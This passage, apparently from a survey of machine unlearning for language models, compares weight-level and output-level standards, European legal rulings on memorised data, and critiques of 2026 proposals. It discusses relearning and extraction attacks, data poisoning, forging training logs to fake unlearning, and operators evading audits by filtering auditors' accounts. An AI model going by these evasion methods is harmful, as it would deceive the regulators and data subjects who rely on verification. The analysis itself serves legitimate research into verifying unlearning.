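where "unlearned" is the model after ordinary unlearning and "filtered" is the model trained on filtered data. If relearning brings the unlearned model to 60%, the filtered one to 20% and the method under test to 30%, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the method does as well as filtering. The score depends on the choice of baseline, though. If ordinary unlearning had held the unlearned model to 40%, the same method would score only 0.5, although it would be just as close to the filtered model as before. It is a useful summary of an experiment, but it doesn't limit what other kinds of fine-tuning could recover.

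Neither paper turns the idea into a guarantee, but the notation of the first section makes it easy to write one. Let A be a fine-tuning procedure, including its data and number of steps, and let K measure how well a model knows the removed material. The standard would then require, for every A in an agreed class and every level t,

Pr[K(A(Θ′)) ≥ t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(A(Θ_R)) ≥ t] + δ.

Any model that meets the weight-level standard also meets this one. If the class includes the option of no fine-tuning, the condition also limits the knowledge retained in the model at release. The (0.1, 20) model would fail for any useful ε and δ, since a single step takes it to 2.400 while the retrained model reaches only 2.005.

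The inequality holds in one direction only, so a model that is harder to teach than a retrained one passes. For example, two equal weights of about 1.414 also give the answer 2, and one step raises that answer to 2.004, compared with 2.005 for the retrained model. The weight-level standard would reject this model, because an observer could easily tell it from a retrained one. That rejection makes little sense for hazardous knowledge, where extra resistance to relearning is an advantage. It does make sense for a withdrawn patient, because if a model were unusually slow to learn the patient's record, anyone who had the record could infer that the hospital group had removed it. Unlearning for privacy therefore needs the inequality in both directions.

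The main difficulty is defining the agreed class of fine-tuning procedures. Tests can show that a model fails under a particular procedure, but a model that passes under twenty may still fail under another. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that questions about other authors' names restored more of the removed information than questions about the removed authors themselves. Few people would have expected this, so a standard could easily leave out such a procedure. The class also has to limit the amount of fine-tuning, because with enough of it even a retrained model learns the removed information and the comparison no longer shows a difference.

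The standard also needs a retrained model, which is missing for hazardous knowledge. A developer could test its unlearning method on a smaller pair of models, one trained on everything and one on filtered data, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean. It is not known whether the result would carry over to a model thousands of times larger. Bakman and colleagues give a reason for caution. They found that random sequences could stay hidden in a model until one gradient step revealed them, and that the number of hidden sequences grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights trained.

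## What data protection and copyright law ask of the model and its answers

European regulators and courts have considered whether a model contains personal data or copies of protected works, and separately whether its answers disclose them. Two regulators' papers from 2024 and two court rulings from November 2025 reach broadly similar conclusions about answers but different ones about models. None adopts a mathematical definition of unlearning or compares a model with a retrained one, so the links this section draws to the weight-level and output-level standards are inferences.

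### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions for all the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal data can remain in a model's parameters in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract them.

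A model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person whose data trained it:

- the probability that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, with little or no use of a query interface
- the probability that someone obtains the data through queries, deliberately or by accident

Regulators have to consider every means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The Board notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting direct extraction, and tells regulators to consider direct access too. A filter around a hosted model therefore addresses only the part of the test that concerns queries.

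The result can also depend on who has access to the model. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods, while an internal model may be accessible only to employees. Regulators may therefore expect different levels of testing and resistance to attack for the two. In both cases the operator has to back up its claim, and regulators should consider unintended disclosure.

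The Board does not discuss closed APIs as a separate case, but they seem to fall in between. An operator would need good evidence about the model's answers, and could rely partly on its own security when arguing that nobody is likely to extract data from the weights. A publisher of weights can't rely on security, and can't recall the file if a better extraction attack appears later.

The anonymity test differs from both unlearning standards because it covers everyone in the training data. If the hospital group retrains without the record of a volunteer who withdrew, the new model meets the weight-level standard exactly, but it is not anonymous if it can reproduce the record of a patient who stayed. It might also disclose the volunteer's diabetes if a sister's record mentions it.

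Conversely, a model could be anonymous before anyone withdraws. The Board names differential privacy as a training technique that regulators should look for. If a model trained without a patient's record would give the patient's correct diagnosis 1% of the time, a guarantee with ε = 1 and a negligible δ allows a model trained with the record to give it up to about 2.7% of the time. The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", so a regulator would have to decide whether that increase matters.

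The European Data Protection Board mentions unlearning only as a possible safeguard. The GDPR lets an operator process personal data without consent for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it, and safeguards can affect that balance. The Board's examples include output filters, a way for people to report memorised data so that the operator can try unlearning it, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". It does not rank removal above suppression or state that either satisfies an erasure request. If an operator trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the dataset or even the model, and may consider retraining when deciding what is proportionate.

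### Hamburg's case for rights over answers only

In July 2024, five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. A language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the associations between fragments. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor the associations relate to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number does. It accepts that attackers have made some fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that such attacks count as a reasonably likely means of identification, since they take great effort and may be illegal in Germany.

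On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model, but not erasure from the model itself. An API operator could then probably meet many requests with a filter. This is less than the output-level standard requires, since refusals usually fail it.

According to the Hamburg authority, data protection law does not cover someone who only downloads and stores a model. Anyone who runs the model as part of a system has to honour requests about its inputs and outputs, and should add their own filters against extraction. A company that uses someone else's model through an API should check that the provider protects against extraction, and agree with the provider on who is responsible for what.

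The argument about fragments is weak because a text file also stores a name as separate characters, and what matters is whether someone can recover the name from their arrangement. The Board similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. National regulators should take the "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so an operator that relies on Hamburg's general conclusion takes a risk. The Board does accept that a particular language model could be anonymous, if the operator can show it.

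The two bodies also differ on models that a developer trained unlawfully. Hamburg holds that the violation doesn't affect later use by others. The Board considers that it may, and expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check how the model was made, unless the model is anonymous. For an open-weight release, every organisation that deploys the model could have to make this check. The Board adds that the GDPR's duty to notify recipients of an erasure may apply between developer and deployer. A publisher of open weights would find that duty hard to fulfil if it doesn't know who has copies.

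### Munich: lyrics in the weights

GEMA, a German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data of the models 4 and 4o, which ran ChatGPT. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. The answers contained recognisable parts of all nine texts, sometimes mixed with invented lines.

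In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) found two infringements and issued a separate order for each. One order in the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models. The other forbids it to reproduce them in the chatbot's answers or make them available to the public there.

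The court's order about the models rests on its finding that the weights fix the work in a physical form that people can perceive, if necessary with technical help, since a chatbot and a screen are enough to make the lyrics readable. The court considered it irrelevant that nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular song. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information throughout the file.

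The court treated the model's answers as evidence of what its weights contain. It reasoned that the lyrics are too long and complex to appear by chance, so a model that returns them in reply to a simple question must have memorised them. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court found the riddle very different from GEMA's questions, which did not steer the model towards individual words.

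If a chatbot recites lyrics, its weights contain them, but a refusal doesn't show that the lyrics are absent, because a filter may be blocking them. The court also held that a copy exists even if making the work perceptible requires full access to the model's parameters, so adding a filter would not satisfy the order about the models.

The judgment also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort, which assumes that an attacker needs the original training data to tell memorised text from invented text. The court records in the facts of the case that researchers can distinguish the two without that data by measuring the model's certainty about its output.

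EU copyright law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court applied this exception to copies that a developer makes while assembling training data, but not to memorised works, because a copy inside the finished model serves no further analysis. On this reasoning, a model that learned only vocabulary and rhyme patterns from the lyrics would contain no copy of them, even if its weights were easy to distinguish from those of a model retrained without them. In that respect, the court's test is looser than the weight-level standard.

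The court refused OpenAI a six-month grace period. GEMA had sent a warning more than a year earlier, and OpenAI estimated that training a new model would take six months. The court thus used the time needed for full retraining to judge how quickly OpenAI could have acted.

According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the ban on storing the lyrics covers infrastructure in Germany. An API operator might comply by hosting the model abroad, but would still have to keep the lyrics out of answers to German users. If the model's weights are open, the court's reasoning suggests that anyone who downloads them to a computer in Germany makes another copy of the lyrics.

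Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Förster (2026) reports that legal scholars disagree about the ruling. Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work.

### London: weights that store no photographs

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled on Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training, which lacked a link to the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by distributing the model there.

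The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because its weights do not store Getty's photographs. The judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). Stability AI's copying of photographs while making the model did not make the model itself an infringing copy.

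The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the model stores its photographs, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. The High Court therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model returns a protected work almost word for word. The judge's description of weights would still be hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling that learned patterns can amount to a copy if the text can be recovered from them.

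Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Getty won a limited finding of trade mark infringement over images from early versions of the model. An API operator can therefore be liable for answers even if the model's weights contain no copy. Blocking prompts can remove part of the problem, as it did in this case.

The ruling favours publishers of weights as long as the model stores no protected works. If a court found that a model did store them, the ruling's finding that an intangible object can be an infringing copy would count against anyone distributing the weights in the UK, even if the publisher filtered prompts on its own service.

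The copyright ruling may be overturned. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability AI liable.

### Removal and suppression

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals that people often group together as "unlearning". Removal takes information out of a model's parameters, and suppression keeps it out of the model's outputs. They argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

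Suppression can leave the weights untouched, as in the package that answers from a retrained model while keeping the old one. Removal can fail to change the answers because a model may produce the same content from other sources. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a developer could remove every picture of Spider-Man from the training data, and the model might still draw him if a user described the costume in enough detail.

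The Munich case shows how this could happen with text. The court notes that researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a cause of memorisation, and popular lyrics appear on many websites. If OpenAI deleted one official copy of a song and retrained, but overlooked a hundred fan pages with the same lyrics, the new model would meet the weight-level standard for the deleted copy but would probably still recite the song. To satisfy the court, OpenAI would have to include every copy of the work in the forget set.

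The table applies the distinction to the legal questions above and shows whether each measure would settle each one. All the entries are inferences.

| Legal question | Perfect output filter, weights unchanged | Retraining without the listed records |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model anonymous? (EDPB) | No, if someone could plausibly extract data from the weights | Not if it can still disclose data about anyone in the remaining records |
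| Has the operator erased the data from its outputs? (HmbBfDI) | Yes | Only if no other record or database supplies the data |
| Does the model contain a copy? (LG München I) | No | Only if the list includes every copy |
| Do the answers contain a copy? (LG München I) | Yes | Only if the list includes every copy |
| Are the weights an infringing copy? (High Court) | Not needed if the weights store no copy | Not needed if the weights store no copy |

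Copyright law gives an operator no reason to hide that a removal took place. A chatbot's refusal to recite a song may reveal that the lyrics were once in the training data, but it does not reproduce any of them. A refusal can also reveal that a patient's record was in the training data, and this matters under data protection law. The Board lists membership inference among the attacks that regulators should expect operators to test. The hospital group therefore has a reason to make its answers resemble a retrained model's, even where a simple refusal would keep the diagnosis secret.

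## Two 2026 proposals for what unlearning should require

Two position papers draw opposite conclusions from the gap between removal and suppression. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should use the term only for methods that aim to match a retrained model. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, want to drop the retrained model as the standard and judge unlearning by how often the finished system produces unwanted output.

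### Matching a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues require an exact list of training records to remove and a retrained model to compare with. Researchers may compare weights or behaviour as long as they state which, so meeting either the weight-level or the output-level standard counts as unlearning. Refusals, filters, edits to single facts and methods that only make certain outputs less likely do not count, and Yoon and colleagues would give each its own name.

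One reason is that a request to forget a topic, unlike a list of records, doesn't specify exactly what the model should forget. For example, someone who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Their other reason is that a model can gain abilities from data without memorising it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and the model's success rate on new problems rises from 40% to 60%. The company then demands removal. If the developer makes the model refuse the original problems, the model will pass any unlearning test on those problems but still solve 60% of new ones. A model retrained without the solutions would solve 40%, so the unlearned model should too. The case comes from Yoon and colleagues, but the percentages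 are invented. They also cite evidence that existing unlearning methods often fail to undo the effects of poisoned data, which attackers plant in a training set to make a model misbehave.

The tests they recommend go further than their definition by checking whether harmless fine-tuning or quantization brings the removed content back. Models that give the same answers can respond differently to fine-tuning, so failing such a test would not refute a claim about behaviour alone.

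Retraining a large language model is often impossible in practice. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be the right definition even if it is hard to reach. When retraining isn't possible, they suggest an explicitly stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set.

### Limits on unwanted output

Alkhatib and colleagues start from a preference for a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private information about that person. The alternative is a model that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information.

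Their definition uses a grader, which may be a person or a program, to score each answer. Let a be 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. An unlearning method satisfies the definition if

P_r(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α, and
P_f(a = 0) ≥ β.

P_r is the probability over inputs like those in the retain set, and P_f is the probability over inputs like those in the forget set. Suppose the hospital group's grader gives a = 1 when an answer about a patient is correct, and the group chooses α = 0.05 and β = 0.99. On average, the model should then correctly answer at least 950 of 1,000 random questions about patients who stayed, and at most 10 of 1,000 about patients who withdrew. The second limit matches one of the paper's examples, a system that emits a user's private information at most 1% of the time.

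The group can check such a promise by sampling. If it asks 299 independently chosen questions about withdrawn patients and the model answers none correctly, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of correct answers is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. A single patient's record may not support that many independent questions.

A high β can itself disclose information. A model that knows nothing about a withdrawn volunteer will answer "does this person have diabetes?" correctly about half the time. With β = 0.99, the model has to get such questions wrong 99% of the time, so anyone who knows this can believe the opposite of its answer. Refusing also gives a = 0 and avoids this problem, but a refusal can reveal that the volunteer withdrew. Alkhatib and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that giving one fixed output for every forgotten input would make those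 inputs easy to identify, but their definition does not rule it out.

β should be about 0.5 for the diabetes question and 0.6 for the mathematics model, which should solve 40% of new problems. Both values depend on how a model trained without the data would behave, so choosing β well can require the retraining that the definition was meant to avoid.

The definition also requires opposite results from the same grader on the two kinds of input, which works if the grader checks correctness. But if the grader gives a = 1 to non-toxic answers, the second condition requires toxic answers to 99% of forgotten inputs. Alkhatib and colleagues list toxicity and bias among the harms their definition can control, but an operator would need a limit in the same direction for all inputs to control them.

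### Small weight changes that ruin a network

The first argument against the retrained reference is that two models can have nearly the same weights and behave very differently. Alkhatib and colleagues took five image classifiers and flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in only the first layer. They tried ten flipping probabilities and reported, for each network, the largest change that moved the full weight vector by at most 2% of its length. They measured accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

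The table adds an estimate of how much the first layer's weights changed. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its magnitude, so flipping a random share p of the weights changes the layer by about 2√p times its norm.

| Network | First-layer weights flipped | Change in all weights | Change in first layer (estimate) | Accuracy lost (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
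| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.31% | 28% | 19.5 | 34.1% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 20% | 1.72% | 89% | 71.4 | 94.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 15% | 1.99% | 77% | 11.9 | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50% | 1.56% | 141% | 81.9 | 99.1% |
| EffNet-B0 | 5% | 1.81% | 45% | 15.3 | 30.4% |

The overall changes look small because the first layer holds a small part of each network's weights. Randomizing the sign of every first-layer weight in ConvNeXt-T reduced its accuracy from about 83% to about 1%. This shows that distance is a poor measure of unlearning, which is a fair criticism of the many papers that report it.

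The example of randomising the first layer does not bear on the weight-level standard, which Alkhatib and colleagues define as (ε,δ)-indistinguishability for every set of weights. One such set contains all the weights that give a ConvNeXt-T less than 10% accuracy. If retraining lands in that set once in a million runs and ε is 1, unlearning may land in it with probability at most 2.7 in a million plus δ. A procedure that randomises the first layer lands in it nearly every time, so it fails the standard. The post-processing rule extends the standard's guarantee to every output, although the researchers write that even certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about outputs.

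In a second test, they added Gaussian noise to all the weights and reported the smallest noise level they tried that lowered accuracy by at least ten points. For ResNet-50, a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 31.7%, and for RepVGG-A2, 0.002 reduced it from 77.0% to 0.1%. This is useful evidence about how much accuracy is lost when a certificate relies on noise. It does not show a gap between weights and behaviour, because in such a certificate the retrained model receives the same noise and would be just as damaged.

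They also compare a network produced by Koloskova and colleagues' certified unlearning method with a retrained one, using heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each network's decision on a forgotten photograph. The maps look different, but this compares one network drawn from each distribution, and two networks retrained with different seeds might also produce different maps.

The argument is partly right, because a weight-level certificate gives no absolute rate. It only limits how much worse the unlearned model can be than a retrained one. If a retrained model would disclose a diagnosis in 0.5% of answers, a certificate with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ limits the unlearned model to 0.82%. Without the retrained model's rate, a patient cannot learn from the certificate how often the system will disclose the diagnosis. When ε is large, the limit is useless even if that rate is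 known.

### A training record that proves nothing

The second argument, that an operator can fake unlearning, rests on Thudi and colleagues' finding that an operator can keep a model unchanged and rewrite its training log. The log lists the weights at each step and the batch used to compute the next weights. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts the log if the results match the logged weights within a small tolerance.

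To replace a batch that contained the withdrawn record, the operator draws many random batches without it, computes the update from each, and logs the batch whose update is closest to the original. For a small network trained on MNIST with batches of 1,000 images, the weights from the forged steps differed from the logged weights by a distance of about 0.000001.

Large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. If single records produce updates with total variance σ², the chance that the average over b records lies further than t from the mean is at most

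σ² / (b·t²).

Two large batches are therefore likely to give nearly the same update, whichever records they contain. Thudi and colleagues prove that forging can succeed at any tolerance above zero if the forger can choose any batch size and collect unlimited new data. The theorem guarantees only that the forged and real training histories match within the tolerance, although Alkhatib and colleagues describe them as identical.

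A small example shows what a forged log does and does not undermine. Suppose four patients are aged 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a training program returns the average age of two picked at random. The six possible pairs are equally likely and give averages of 40, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80. If the 90-year-old withdraws, retraining gives 40, 50 or 60.

Suppose the original model was 60, the average for the patients aged 30 and 90. The operator can leave it unchanged and show a false log listing the patients aged 50 and 70, whose ages also average 60. Nobody can detect the lie from the model or the log, so the log doesn't prove unlearning. But leaving the model unchanged is still not unlearning under the weight-level standard, because across many runs that policy returns 70 or 80 a third of the time, and retraining never does.

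Thudi and colleagues also point out that an operator who can choose how retraining samples its batches may be able to favour batches that reproduce the original model, and so make the two distributions agree. The definition therefore has to fix the retraining program before the deletion request arrives. They answer "not exactly" to the question of whether their work undoes all earlier progress, and suggest redefining unlearning with more restrictions on the training process.

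### How hard forging is in practice

Whether a forged log would pass inspection depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors of existing attacks with the error from honestly recomputing the original weights. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the honest error was at most about 0.000001. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged error was at least 10,000 times the honest error, so a verifier who knew the normal error would reject the log.

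Replacing a single example is easier, which is the usual case when one patient withdraws. With batches of 100 and a low-precision number format, the forged errors were sometimes about as small as the honest ones. But the forger has to succeed every time the example appears, which is once per epoch. The attacks did badly at steps where the network's loss on that example was still high, as it often is early in training.

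Verifiers also have trouble choosing how much error to tolerate. In one setting, recomputing a log on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of about 0.00000001, and a different type gave errors ten times as large. A verifier who allowed only the smaller error would reject some honest operators, and one who allowed much more would let better forgeries through. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) avoids this choice by giving conditions that a verifier can check on a logged step and that, if met, prove no other batch could have produced exactly that update. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. However, the guarantee covers only exact matches, and Suliman and colleagues point out that demanding zero error is unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable.

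A forger might construct new data instead of searching existing records. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues show that two different examples with ordinary labels can never give the same update when each is used alone. For larger batches, they prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many other batches give the same update. These batches contain arbitrary real numbers, whereas pixels in genuine images are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find a valid forgery and conjecture that the search is infeasible.

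Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare forged records are. Under mild conditions, the records whose update matches a given one within tolerance t occupy a volume of at most about t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of features and r depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with ten features a tolerance ten times stricter makes this bound 10,000 times smaller. A randomly drawn record is therefore very unlikely to match, and they expect statistical tests to expose engineered ones. Their probability result assumes data spread smoothly over the possible values, so it is less informative about a dataset that already contains near-copies of the withdrawn record.

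Cryptography can replace the log with a stronger proof. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator commits to a dataset and a model, retrains without the withdrawn records, and proves that the new model came from the reduced dataset. The operator must select batches using random numbers that anyone can verify, so it cannot pick convenient ones. The method requires full retraining, plus additional computation for the proof.

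Near-copies remain a difficulty for Wang and colleagues because a copy of the withdrawn record produces the same updates however the batches are chosen. Their proposal requires the operator to flag records whose updates resemble those of the withdrawn one. If the copy is in the retain set, though, a retrained model would also learn from it, so its influence reflects an incomplete forget set rather than a failure of unlearning under either standard.

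Checks that rely on neither logs nor cryptography are even weaker. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes ways for a dishonest provider to pass both main types of existing check while keeping the withdrawn information. Audits such as the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues can refute a claimed ε without a training log, but they cannot confirm it.

### What an output test can establish

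Alkhatib and colleagues argue that compliance with their definition cannot be forged, since anyone with labelled examples from the retain and forget sets can test the outputs. That is true because the definition does not require deletion. An operator that keeps the original weights and adds a good filter satisfies it without forging anything, so passing the test is not evidence of deletion.

The test needs correct answers about withdrawn patients, which come from the records that the hospital group had to delete. Either the group keeps some of those records for testing or the patients run the tests themselves. An operator could also cheat by recognising an auditor's account and applying a stricter filter to it. This is harder with a published file of weights, which an auditor can download anonymously and run.

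### When retraining does not remove the content

The third argument is that a retrained model may still produce the unwanted content. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from an image generator trained only on openly licensed photographs. They also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, here 95%. Retraining without some ImageNet images cut accuracy on them from 84% to 33%, but the share whose label set missed the right label rose only from 6% to 8%. Their Harry Potter example is weaker because it comes from a model that was approximately unlearned, not retrained. The argument is sound against anyone who promises that retraining will stop a particular output. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can still produce such content but reject the conclusion.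 They argue that if the remaining, authorised data support an answer, the unlearned model should be able to give it, and that an operator who blocks it anyway is enforcing a policy rather than unlearning. A rights holder who wants the pictures to stop would still need that policy.

### Objections and a concession

Alkhatib and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that data protection law mainly concerns how operators use personal data, so a promise about outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that unlearning has purposes beyond legal compliance, and they leave the legal duty to separate work on protecting weights. In effect, they accept the objection in the case of a patient who withdraws under the GDPR.

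Another objection is that someone has to choose the grader in advance, while indistinguishability covers every risk at once. They answer that an explicit grader makes the intended protection clear, and that indistinguishability is less general than it appears because models with close weights can behave differently and retrained models can misbehave. The first half of the answer is convincing, since a patient can understand "at most 1% of answers" more easily than a value of ε. The second half relies partly on the weight-distance argument, which does not apply to the distributional definition. A weight-level guarantee does cover graders that nobody has thought of yet, though only relative to a retrained model.

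The remaining objection is that the statistical guarantees assume real questions resemble the ones in the test, while an attacker chooses questions to extract the data. With β = 0.99, a model may answer one question in every hundred about a withdrawn patient correctly each time, and that question could be about the diagnosis. An attacker who finds it can ask only that question. The researchers call this limitation substantive but manageable, and point to versions of conformal prediction that allow for a shift between test data and real use. Such methods generally need an estimate of the shift or a limit on its size, which an attacker does not provide.

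They also argue that the field should pursue output control alongside "parameter-level robustness", which would keep adversaries from reconstructing training records from the weights, and they call the two tasks necessary and complementary. Their definition offers no way to measure parameter-level robustness. An (α,β) guarantee also applies to one particular system, so anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model creates a new, untested system, and small amounts of fine-tuning can bring suppressed knowledge back.
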